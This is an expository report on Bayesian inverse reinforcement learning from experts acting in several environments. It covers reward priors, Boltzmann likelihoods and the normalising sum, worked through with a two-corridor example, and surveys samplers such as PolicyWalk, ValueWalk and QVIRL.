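# Inverse reinforcement learning from experts acting across multiple environments

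## Inferring what an expert wants from what the expert does

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a number that scores each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that explains it. The agent being observed, whether a person, an animal or a program, is called the expert, and whoever infers the reward is called the learner.

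*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to merge into heavy traffic. The car can learn how a typical driver weighs speed against safety from recordings of earlier drivers on the same kind of ramp. On a much larger scale, Google Maps engineers fitted a model of travellers' route preferences, with 360 million parameters, to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Rawat and Rust (2026) know of no larger published application. Their survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also covers dynamic discrete choice, a branch of economics that studied the same question separately and arrived at much the same mathematics.

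### The decision model

Most of this work describes the expert's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which is a model of choice made step by step. An MDP has five parts:

- a set of states $s$, each a full description of the situation at one moment;
- a set of actions $a$;
- the dynamics $T(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less;
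- a reward function $R(s)$, which gives each state a number.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The environment is everything in the Markov decision process except the reward function, so it describes what can happen without specifying what anyone wants.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting. It gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. The value of a policy from some state is the discounted reward it can expect to collect from there on:

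$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that lies three steps ahead is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$ now.

The quantity that matters most for inference is the optimal Q-value, $Q^*(s,a)$. This is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. It obeys the Bellman equation, which in words runs: the worth of an action is the reward here, plus the discounted worth of the best action available wherever it leads, averaged over the places it might lead. In symbols,

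$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

The equation has exactly one solution, even though $Q^*$ appears on both sides. Substituting any guess for $Q^*$ into the right-hand side gives a new guess whose largest error is at most $\gamma$ times that of the old one. Repeating this converges to $Q^*$ from any starting guess. In each state, a perfect expert picks an action with the highest $Q^*$.

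The reasoning so far runs forwards, from reward and environment to behaviour. The Q-values depend on both the reward and the dynamics, so two experts with the same reward can behave differently if their environments have different dynamics.

### The inverse problem

Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives his definition as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given what the agent senses, a model of the environment, and "measurement of the agent's behaviour over time, in a variety of circumstances". Much of the research that followed left out the variety of circumstances. According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), most work up to then inferred the reward from data gathered in one fixed environment.

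A learner can copy the expert without inferring a reward. Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to do this, treats each recorded state and action as a training example and fits a policy directly. This may be enough if the learner will only act in the same environment as the expert.

A policy reflects both what the agent wants and what the environment allows. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) attribute rewards to the agent's motives, and policies to planning with those motives under particular dynamics. If the dynamics change, the plan becomes outdated even though the motives are the same. Arora and Doshi point out that even a change in how noisy the transitions are can make a learned policy useless, and that there is no straightforward way to repair it. A learner that has the reward can instead solve the Bellman equation again for the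 new environment.

Economists make the sharpest version of this argument because they often have to predict the effect of a change that nobody has tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied little over the years. Records of what Danes bought under the high tax are therefore not enough to predict what they would buy under a low one. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated the preferences behind the purchases, then used them to simulate the car market under other tax rates. In their simulations, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol left most citizens better off, increased revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. This prediction is only as good as the estimated preferences, but it could not have been made by copying past behaviour.

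The learner has to recover the right reward, but many rewards usually fit the expert's behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this problem degeneracy. For a given policy, there is a large set of reward functions under which that policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always belongs to the set, because it makes all actions equally good. The set can also include more plausible rewards. Ramachandran and Amir give an example of a small MDP in which the expert keeps returning to one state, from which it moves at random to any of three states, including the same one. A high reward at any one of the three would explain what the expert does.

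Their response was to stop asking for a single answer and keep a probability for each candidate. Bayes' rule does the bookkeeping. For a reward $R$ and demonstrations $D$, meaning recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions,

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R),$$

so that belief after seeing the data (the posterior) is proportional to the probability of the data under that reward (the likelihood) times the belief held beforehand (the prior). The likelihood requires an assumption about how the expert chooses actions.

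### One reward or several, one environment or several

Demonstrations often come from more than one source, but the terms for this, such as "multiple experts" and "multi-task", each refer to different problems in different papers. The important distinction is which part of the model varies between demonstrations and which part stays fixed.

This report considers experts who pursue the same reward in several environments with different dynamics. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) study this case in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where "multiple experts" means agents who share a reward but face different transition probabilities or discount factors. Their equations apply equally to two people or to one person on two different days. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse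 Reinforcement Learning*, give practical examples. A robotics lab can change the mass or friction of the objects an operator handles, and a driving simulator can change the road conditions. Such changes are easier to arrange than more of a skilled operator's time.

A reward shared across environments can depend on the state alone or on the action as well. When Buening and colleagues (2022) extend an existing algorithm to several environments in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they let the reward depend only on the state, because the meaning of an action changes with the dynamics. Turning a steering wheel left, for example, has a different effect on ice. Other work, including that of Rolland and colleagues, lets the reward depend on the action too, which is coherent as long as the expert cares about the action itself, for instance because it takes effort.

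A different problem arises when experts in the same environment have different rewards. Tran and colleagues give the example of commuters on one network, who differ in how much they care about speed, cost and crowding, and who will all re-route differently if a train line closes. The learner must not treat their demonstrations as if they all came from one expert. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, warn that fitting one reward to such a mixture gives an average that represents none of the experts. They simulated ten demonstrations from experts who favoured red objects on a grid and ten from experts who favoured blue ones, and their method sorted all twenty into the correct two groups.

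Sorting the experts was easier than recovering their rewards. With all weight vectors scaled to length one, the inferred reward weights were on average 1.355 from the true ones, only slightly closer than two unrelated vectors, which would be about 1.414 apart. The experts who loved blue could appear only as experts who avoided red, because the default grid contained no blue objects and no method could have inferred a love of blue from behaviour on it.

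*Bayesian Multitask Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) gives each demonstration its own reward function, so the same model covers both one expert working on different tasks and different experts with their own preferences working on the same task. This is a sensible way to handle both cases, but it connects the demonstrations only loosely, through a common prior. If the demonstrations shared one unknown reward function, every demonstration would be evidence about it.

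Experts may also differ in skill. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) consider a single environment and assume that no demonstrator acts optimally. Each demonstrator has a declared bound on how far their discounted reward falls short of the best possible. The learner keeps every reward function consistent with all the bounds, so adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. The method depends on accurate bounds, because a bound that understates a demonstrator's shortfall can rule out the true reward. A reward that is the same for every state and action remains in the set however much data is added, because every policy is optimal under it.

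Real data can combine all of these. A learner watching ten drivers in ten cities may face differences in roads, tastes and skill at once. If its model doesn't account for one of these differences, the learner will mistake it for another. For example, it can infer that a driver prefers a detour when the driver (in fact) took a wrong turn or the usual road was closed.

### Two corridors

A small example shows what we can miss by observing an expert in only one environment. An expert stands at a junction between two one-way corridors, one to the left and one to the right. In environment 1, the left corridor leads to place A in one step, and the right corridor leads to place B in three. In environment 2, a wall closes off A, so the left corridor ends in a dead end with no reward. The right corridor is unchanged. Once the expert reaches A, B or the dead end, it can gain no further reward.

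The learner knows both layouts, and considers three rewards. Under "A only", reaching A is worth 1 and everything else 0. Under "B only", the same holds for B. Under "both", A and B are worth 1 each. The discount factor is 0.9. In environment 1, if the expert wants A, going left is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$: no reward at the junction, then A one step later. If the expert wants B, going right is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$. The full set of optimal Q-values at the junction is:

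| Reward | Environment 1, left | Environment 1, right | Environment 2, left | Environment 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 0.729 | 0 | 0.729 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0 | 0.729 |

Suppose the learner watches a perfect expert go left in environment 1. This rules out "B only", under which the expert would have gone right, but it doesn't distinguish "A only" from "both". An expert who wants only A goes left because nothing it wants is on the right. An expert who likes both places equally goes left because A is nearer, which makes it worth 0.9, compared with 0.729 for B. The junction is the only place with a real choice, so these two experts act identically throughout environment 1, and further demonstrations there would be the same as the first.

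Bayes' rule gives the same result. Both rewards assign probability 1 to what the learner saw, so the likelihoods cancel:

$$\frac{P(\text{A only} \mid D)}{P(\text{both} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{A only})}{P(\text{both})}.$$

The learner's odds are the same as at the start. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses the standard term "feasible set" for all the rewards consistent with the expert's policy and the assumed model of behaviour. Here the feasible set contains "A only" and "both".

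In environment 1, going right would reduce the expert's return by 0.9 under "A only" but by just 0.171 under "both". A perfect expert chooses the action with the higher return no matter how small the gap, so the learner can't detect this difference from the expert's actions.

This would matter a lot if the learner then had to act for the expert in environment 2. A copied policy would go left, into the dead end. A learner that had settled on "A only" would expect no reward in either direction and have no reason to prefer one. If the truth is "both", going right would still earn 0.729.

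## The Bayesian model for a single environment

In environment 1, watching a perfect expert couldn't help the learner tell "A only" from "both". An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more if the mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, because the frequency of a mistake then indicates how much reward it loses. Ramachandran and Amir assumed this kind of expert in 2007, and much of the later Bayesian work starts from their model.

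### Priors over rewards

In an environment with $N$ states, a reward function is a list of $N$ numbers, and the prior is a probability distribution over such lists. Ramachandran and Amir mostly treat the states' rewards as independent draws from the same distribution. A learner who knows only that rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ can use a uniform prior. If most states probably have negligible rewards, the learner can use a Gaussian prior (density proportional to $e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$) or a Laplace prior (proportional to $e^{-|r|/\sigma}$), both of which concentrate probability near zero. The Laplace prior has a sharper peak and heavier tails, so it makes occasional large rewards more likely.

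For planning problems, in which a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones, they suggest a Beta prior. With $x = r/R_{\max}$, its density is proportional to $1/\sqrt{x(1-x)}$, which peaks at both ends of the range. This density is symmetric, so it makes high rewards as likely as low ones. A Beta distribution with more weight on low rewards would fit their description better.

Their last prior drops the independence between states. In an adventure game, a state might be a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the player has the key and whether the door is locked. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one fact, and neighbours often deserve similar rewards, since a locked door no longer matters once the player has the treasure. The Ising prior, which comes from the physics of magnets, expresses this as

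$$P(R) \propto \exp\Big(-J \sum_{(s,s')} R(s)R(s') - H\sum_s R(s)\Big),$$

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbours. With a negative $J$, lists in which neighbours have rewards of the same sign become more probable. $H$ pushes all the rewards up or down together.

### From actions to a likelihood

The demonstrations are state-action pairs $(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_k,a_k)$. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert tries to maximise its total reward, which excludes an expert who takes random actions to explore. They also assume that the expert follows a stationary policy, meaning that its way of choosing actions doesn't change over time or depend on what happened earlier. An expert who is still learning the task would violate this second assumption.

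Stationarity allows the learner to multiply the probabilities of the separate choices:

$$P(D \mid R) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(a_i \mid s_i, R).$$

The dynamics also affect which states the expert reaches, but they contribute the same factor to the likelihood under every reward, so that factor cancels when the learner compares rewards.

The learner now needs a choice model, which is a rule giving the probability of each action under a given reward. The usual one is

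$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q^*(s,b;R)}}.$$

An expert who follows this rule is Boltzmann-rational. The rationality parameter $\beta$ controls how reliably the expert picks better actions. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches a perfect expert. The choice probabilities depend only on differences between Q-values. If one action's Q-value is $g$ higher than another's, the expert is $e^{\beta g}$ times as likely to take it. With $\beta = 5$, a gap of 0.171 makes the better action about 2.4 times as likely, and a gap of 0.9 makes it 90 times as likely. Other choice models could replace this one in the formula.

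Multiplying by the prior gives the posterior:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s_i,a_i;R)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*(s_i,b;R)}}.$$

### The sum in the denominator

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) write the probability of one state-action pair differently, as $\frac{1}{Z_i}e^{\beta Q^*(s_i,a_i;R)}$, where $Z_i$ is a normalising constant that they don't write out. They then merge the constants into $Z'$, which gives the posterior $\frac{1}{Z'}e^{\beta \sum_i Q^*(s_i,a_i;R)}P(R)$. They note that $Z'$ is hard to compute, but that it cancels because their algorithm needs only the ratio of the posterior at two rewards.

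This is correct for one of the two quantities hidden in $Z'$. The overall probability of the data, $P(D)$, averages over all rewards, so it is the same number for every candidate and does cancel. The sum over actions, $Z(s,R) = \sum_b e^{\beta Q^*(s,b;R)}$, is different for each reward. It stays in the ratio:

$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid D)}{P(R_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)} \prod_i \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s_i,a_i;R_1)}}{e^{\beta Q^*(s_i,a_i;R_2)}} \cdot \frac{Z(s_i,R_2)}{Z(s_i,R_1)}.$$

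To see what goes wrong without the last factor, add a constant $c$ to the reward of every state. Every optimal Q-value then rises by $c/(1-\gamma)$. To check this, put $Q^* + c/(1-\gamma)$ into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with the new reward. The result is

$$R(s) + c + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') + \frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma} = Q^*(s,a) + \frac{c}{1-\gamma},$$

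so the shifted values solve the equation, and the equation has only one solution. The shift multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{\beta c/(1-\gamma)}$, and the action probabilities stay the same. This is as it should be, because a bonus that arrives whatever the expert does gives it no reason to change its behaviour. Without the denominator, the same shift multiplies the weight of the reward by $e^{\beta c/(1-\gamma)}$ for each observation.

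In the corridor example, suppose the expert goes left in environment 1 and $\beta = 5$. The unnormalised weight of "A only" is $e^{5 \times 0.9} \approx 90$, and that of "B only" is $e^0 = 1$. If we add 0.1 to "B only" in every state, including the final state where the expert stays for good, going left is worth $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$ and the weight rises to $e^5 \approx 148$. Without the denominator, the learner therefore favours a reward under which the expert wants B, even though it saw the expert turn away from B. With the denominator, this reward gives "left" a probability of 0.025, the same as "B only" does.

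Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, found the same failure with a robot arm learning how to hold a cup. They used a related choice model that scores whole trajectories rather than single actions. In their example, the human wants the cup either horizontal or vertical, and the formula for "vertical" gives higher scores at every angle. A person who holds the cup perfectly horizontal scores −5 under "horizontal" and about −1.57 under "vertical". A learner that ignores the normaliser therefore infers "vertical" from this demonstration, and a higher $\beta$ makes it more confident in the wrong answer.

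They prove that a learner can ignore the normaliser if it is the same for every candidate reward. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, with weight vectors of length one, this holds when the feature totals of the possible trajectories form a sphere centred on zero, but real tasks rarely meet this condition. In simulations of three robot tasks, with 100 simulated people giving three demonstrations each, ignoring the normaliser produced the largest errors in every task.

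Inverse reward design, a related method for learning from a reward that a designer wrote down, needs a normaliser for the same reason. According to *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), the normaliser calibrates the inference so that a reward gets no credit for raising the score of all trajectories at once.

It isn't clear which version the 2007 experiments used. The symbol $Z_i$ could stand for the sum over actions, but the paper's convergence proof leaves it out. Among later papers, *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011), *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) write out the sum over actions. Arora and Doshi's survey and *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) give the likelihood only as "proportional to" the exponential. This proportionality holds across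 actions for a fixed reward, but a posterior compares likelihoods across rewards, where it does not hold.

With a handful of actions, the correction takes almost no extra computation, because a program that has computed $Q^*$ for one action usually has it for the others. The correction becomes hard to compute when the expert chooses among a continuum of trajectories, since the sum becomes an integral that nobody can compute exactly. Hoegerman and Losey simulate an extra trajectory for each proposed reward and build the comparison so that the two normalisers cancel. Their method gave the most accurate estimates in all three of their simulated tasks.

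### The corridors with an expert who errs

The calculation for environment 1 uses $\beta = 5$ and a prior of one third on each reward. Each demonstration contributes one factor to the likelihood, for the choice at the junction. The probability of going left is $e^{4.5}/(e^{4.5}+1) \approx 0.989$ under "A only", $e^{4.5}/(e^{4.5}+e^{3.645}) \approx 0.702$ under "both", and $1/(1+e^{3.645}) \approx 0.025$ under "B only". Dividing each probability by the sum of the three gives the posterior after one "left". Raising each to the tenth power before dividing by the new sum gives the posterior after ten.

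| Reward | Probability of "left" | Posterior after one "left" | After ten "lefts" | After nine "lefts" and one "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.989 | 0.576 | 0.969 | 0.447 |
| both | 0.702 | 0.409 | 0.031 | 0.553 |
| B only | 0.025 | 0.015 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

With a perfect expert, the odds between "A only" and "both" never changed. Here ten demonstrations favour "A only" by about 31 to 1, although all ten show the same action, "left", which is the best action under both rewards.

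The learner favors "only A" over "both" because the expert never went right in ten trips. An expert who likes both places loses only 0.171 by going right, and at $\beta = 5$ it should make that mistake about three times in ten. The probability that it makes no mistakes in ten trips is about 0.03. An expert who wants only A would lose 0.9 by going right, so the learner should expect ten trips without a mistake. A single "right" among the ten would put "both" back in the lead.

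So the learner has inferred something about B without seeing the expert at B or anywhere near it. This inference depends on the value of $\beta$ that the learner assumes. If the expert likes both places but is careful, with a $\beta$ of 50, it would go left more than 99.9 percent of the time. A learner that assumed a $\beta$ of 5 would then confidently conclude that the expert doesn't care about B.

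All of this information comes from the denominator. Going left has the same Q-value, 0.9, under "A only" and "both", so their unnormalised weights are equal after any number of demonstrations.

### Sampling from the posterior

The posterior over three candidate rewards can be listed in a table, but when a reward can assign any real number to each state, the candidates form a continuum and the posterior has no convenient formula. Ramachandran and Amir therefore draw samples from the posterior and average them. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to move among the candidates, spending time at each in proportion to its posterior probability.

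PolicyWalk lays a grid over the space of reward lists, starts at a random grid point $R$, and computes the optimal policy there. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a neighbouring grid point $\tilde R$ at random.
2. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under $\tilde R$. For a fixed policy these are linear in the reward, so this is much cheaper than solving the Bellman equation from scratch.
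3. If some action now beats the one the policy recommends, the policy is no longer optimal. Update it, starting from the old policy, which usually needs only a few steps.
4. Move to $\tilde R$ with probability $\min\{1, P(\tilde R \mid D)/P(R \mid D)\}$, and otherwise stay.

Step 4 is where the ratio comes in, and so it is where a missing denominator would send the walk towards the wrong rewards.

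Such a walk can take a very long time to lose its dependence on its starting point. Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior, and with $R_{\max}$ of order $1/N$, PolicyWalk comes within error $\varepsilon$ of the posterior in $O(N^2 \log 1/\varepsilon)$ steps. Arora and Doshi report the polynomial running time but omit the condition on $R_{\max}$, which matters a great deal.

The proof relies on a theorem by Applegate and Kannan about functions whose logarithm is nearly concave. Take two reward lists and a point on the line between them. The log posterior at that point may lie below the straight-line interpolation, but by no more than some slack $b$. The bound on the number of steps contains the factor $e^{2b}$, and the proof gives

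$$b = \frac{2\beta N R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $R_{\max}$ is fixed, $b$ grows with $N$ and the bound is exponential in the number of states. If $R_{\max}$ shrinks like $1/N$, $b$ stays constant but can still be large. With $\beta = 5$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 1/N$, $b$ is 100 and $e^{2b}$ is about $10^{87}$.

The $N$ in this formula is also a mistake. The proof uses the number of states, but the exponent sums one Q-value per observation, so the slack grows with the number of observed pairs $k$. More demonstrations therefore require even smaller rewards. The missing sum over actions matters less here. With it restored, the log-probability of each choice stays within $2\beta R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ of its value for an expert choosing at random, so the slack at most doubles and the argument still holds.

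Restricting rewards to small values changes the likelihood, although it doesn't change the optimal policy. Dividing all rewards by $N$ divides all Q-values by $N$, which has the same effect on the likelihood as leaving the rewards alone and dividing $\beta$ by $N$. Ramachandran and Amir write that small rewards are "not really a restriction" because one can multiply the mean reward by a constant afterwards, but this argument considers only the policy. In an environment with 1,000 states and rewards of at most 1/1000, with $\beta = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the best action in any state can be at most about 11 percent more likely than the worst, so the theorem guarantees fast sampling for an expert who acts almost at random.

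We can test the defence on the corridors by shrinking the three rewards by a factor of ten, keeping $\beta = 5$, and letting the expert go left once. The posterior for "B only" is then 0.27 instead of 0.015, and the posterior for "A only" is 0.40 instead of 0.58. The mean rewards of A and B, multiplied by ten to undo the shrinking, are 0.734 and 0.604, compared with 0.985 and 0.424 originally. No rescaling turns one pair into the other, and the difference can change a plan. If the two corridors swapped lengths, so that B was one step away and A three, a learner with the original estimates would still go to A (0.718 against 0.381), but a learner who shrank and rescaled the rewards would go to B (0.544 against 0.535).

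A learner can avoid this by multiplying $\beta$ by $N$ when it divides the rewards by $N$. The posterior then keeps its shape, but $b$ grows with $N$ again and the guarantee no longer holds. The learner can instead change the likelihood. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) rescales the Q-values inside the choice model, so that multiplying the reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it leaves the likelihood unchanged, and the defence would work under that model.

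### Planning with the mean reward

The posterior describes many rewards, and each may have a different best policy, but the learner has to follow one policy. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the learner can find the best compromise by averaging the rewards and planning for the average.

For a fixed policy $\pi$, let $T^\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the expert follows it. The values of all states satisfy $V^\pi = R + \gamma T^\pi V^\pi$, so

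$$V^\pi(R) = (I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1} R.$$

This is linear in $R$, so the average value of a policy over the posterior equals its value under the average reward: $\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(R)] = V^\pi(\mathbb{E}[R])$. Define the policy loss as what the learner gives up by following $\pi$ instead of the best policy for the true reward, added up over the states:

$$L(R,\pi) = \sum_s \big[V^*(s;R) - V^\pi(s;R)\big].$$

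The expected loss is $\sum_s \mathbb{E}[V^*(s;R)] - \sum_s V^\pi(s;\mathbb{E}[R])$. The first sum doesn't depend on $\pi$. The optimal policy for the mean reward maximizes $V^\pi(s;\mathbb{E}[R])$ in every state at once, so it maximizes the second sum and minimizes the expected loss.

The paper states the result for every $p$, measuring loss by the $p$-norm of the vector of losses in all states, but the argument works only for $p = 1$, which is the sum above. For a counterexample with $p = 2$, take two separate junctions and two equally likely rewards, X and Y. At the first junction, one action loses 1 if X is true and the other loses 5 if Y is true, so the learner should clearly choose the first action. At the second, one action loses 1.1 under X and the other loses 1 under Y. The mean reward favours the smaller expected loss, 0.5 over 0.55, so the learner loses 1 at one of the junctions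 whichever reward is true, and its expected loss is 1. Choosing the other action at the second junction puts both losses under X, where they combine to $\sqrt{1 + 1.21} \approx 1.49$, so the expected loss is only 0.74. The sum is the natural measure in most applications, and the paper's experiments use it.

If the aim is to estimate the reward itself, the posterior mean minimises the expected squared error and the posterior median minimises the expected absolute error. Another option is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the reward at which the posterior peaks. Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's algorithm from 2000 returns the MAP estimate for a Laplace prior when the expert's policy is optimal and the learner knows all of it.

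### The 2007 experiments

Ramachandran and Amir compared their method with Ng and Russell's on random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states, with rewards drawn from a Gaussian distribution. They simulated two experts. One learned its policy by trial and error, and they stopped its training before the policy became optimal. The other maximised its reward over a limited number of steps ahead. Neither expert was designed to follow the Boltzmann rule, and the learner's uniform prior didn't match the Gaussian rewards, so the test was not set up to favour the model. The Bayesian method came substantially closer to the true rewards and lost less reward when it acted on its estimates.

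They also checked the posterior itself on a 16-state MDP by comparing their samples with rewards that had actually produced the same demonstration. Scatter plots of the two sets looked very similar. In the last experiment, on computer-generated adventure games, the Ising prior gave clearly better reward estimates than the uniform and Gaussian priors.

### The most probable reward

Choi and Kim argued that the posterior mean is the wrong summary. Their example has five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between them, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the best policy always tries to move right. The learner sees the optimal action in every state and has to estimate only the two end rewards. Even with a prior centred on the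 true rewards, the optimal policy for the posterior mean takes the wrong action in the leftmost state, contradicting the demonstration. With a uniform prior, it is wrong in two states. The MAP reward gives the right policy in both cases.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. The model allows the expert to make mistakes, so the posterior gives some probability to rewards under which the demonstrated action was a mistake, and these rewards affect the mean. Planning with the mean is best on average if the learner's beliefs are right, but it won't necessarily reproduce the demonstration. A weakness of the MAP estimate is that the posterior's peak can be high and narrow and contain little of the probability. The peak also moves if one describes the same rewards on a different scale, for example by their cubes.

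Choi and Kim search for the maximum of the log posterior by gradient ascent. They prove that $Q^*$ is a convex function of the reward and is differentiable almost everywhere, so the gradient nearly always exists. All rewards with the same optimal policy form a region with flat sides, and storing the policy for each region visited made the program 1.5 to 4.2 times faster. The search may still end at a local maximum.

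They tested both estimates on gridworlds of 576 and 1,024 states, in which an agent moves between squares. With the correct Gaussian prior, the MAP policy had a lower loss than the posterior-mean policy in all four settings where they report both. The gap was large in one setting (0.16 against 2.21) and small in the other three (0.45 against 0.54, for example). They report only MAP results for the two settings with the most reward weights (576 and 1,024).

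In Choi and Kim's table, whether MAP does better than the posterior mean depends on the prior, although they describe it as consistently better. With a uniform prior, the MAP weights were further from the truth than the mean in all four settings (4.45 against 3.27 in the smallest), and the policy comparison was mixed. A flat prior does not keep the peak near sensible values, while averaging still pulls the estimate towards the middle. On a simulated racetrack with 3,150 states, the learner imitated a driver who liked speed and reached the goal in about 20 steps. The MAP policy took about 25 steps and the posterior-mean policy about 33.

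### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

Finding only the posterior's peak is fast, but it discards the uncertainty that was the reason for using Bayes' rule. Other researchers kept the whole posterior and looked for faster ways to compute it. Michini and How, for instance, left out states unlike any the expert had visited, as Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) describe in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*.

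Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a neater solution. Getting from a reward to its Q-values means solving a planning problem, and PolicyWalk has to do at least part of this at every step. Getting from Q-values to the reward takes only one subtraction per state and action:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

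Their algorithm, ValueWalk, therefore samples Q-values. It uses each proposal directly in the likelihood, then computes the matching reward and that reward's prior probability. A correction factor, the determinant of a matrix, accounts for how converting Q-values to rewards stretches some regions and squeezes others. Because every step is simple arithmetic, the program can also compute the slope of the posterior and use it to make long moves to other probable points, a technique called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. PolicyWalk, by contrast, moves only to a neighbouring grid point at each step.

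They measured how many seconds each method needed per effective sample. The number of effective samples is lower when samples closely resemble each other. They also ran PolicyWalk with the longer moves to separate the effects of the two improvements.

| Method | Gridworld with 9 states | With 36 states | With 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| PolicyWalk with long moves | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
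| Original PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |

At 144 states, ValueWalk was about 320 times as fast as the original PolicyWalk and 24 times as fast as the improved version. ValueWalk's and PolicyWalk's samples agreed on the smallest grid, where they were compared.

Those samples also show the value of a full posterior. The expert on this grid heads for a corner that ends the episode. It may like the corner, or it may dislike every other state and want to leave. A single reward estimate would represent only one of these explanations. The posterior includes both, and the corner's reward is negative only when the rewards of other states are negative too.

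ValueWalk remains slow on larger problems. Training on three standard control tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, took between 2 and 19 hours, while AVRIL, an earlier method by Chan and van der Schaar, took 1 to 5 minutes. AVRIL uses variational inference, which fits a distribution with a simple shape to the posterior instead of sampling from it. But it keeps only one estimate of the Q-values, so it understates how uncertain the reward is. Much the same team that developed ValueWalk tried AVRIL in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where they needed a posterior to decide which demonstrations to ask for. They found its uncertainty estimates unreliable and went back to PolicyWalk and ValueWalk.

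Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) have since combined the two ideas in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, QVIRL, fits a distribution to the Q-values, including the correlations between them. The correlations are essential because adding a constant to all the Q-values in a state doesn't change the likelihood, so the difference between two actions' Q-values may be well determined even when both values are uncertain.

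QVIRL was tested on 100 random gridworlds of 64 states, with five short demonstrations in each. If a posterior is well calibrated, its 90 percent intervals should contain the true reward about 90 percent of the time. QVIRL's intervals contained it 90 percent of the time, ValueWalk's 89 percent and AVRIL's 52 percent. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100, policies based on QVIRL's mean reward scored 71, compared with 75 for ValueWalk.

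QVIRL is also the first Bayesian method to learn from raw images. Given 20 demonstrations of the Atari game Pong, it reached an average score of 19.7, compared with 20.0 for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no posterior. On Space Invaders, it scored 701 and IQ-Learn scored 740. The simulated experts in both the gridworlds and the Atari games were Boltzmann-rational, which matches the learner's model of them.

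## How the expert is assumed to choose actions

In the corridor example, the learner came to doubt that the expert cared about place B, although it never saw the expert near B. That conclusion depends on the Boltzmann rule, and the same ten trips support different conclusions under other choice models. Two of the models below give the same action probabilities and differ only in why the expert's behaviour looks random. The learner can't tell which of the two is right by watching the expert, but the answer affects whether it should expect to do better or worse than the expert.

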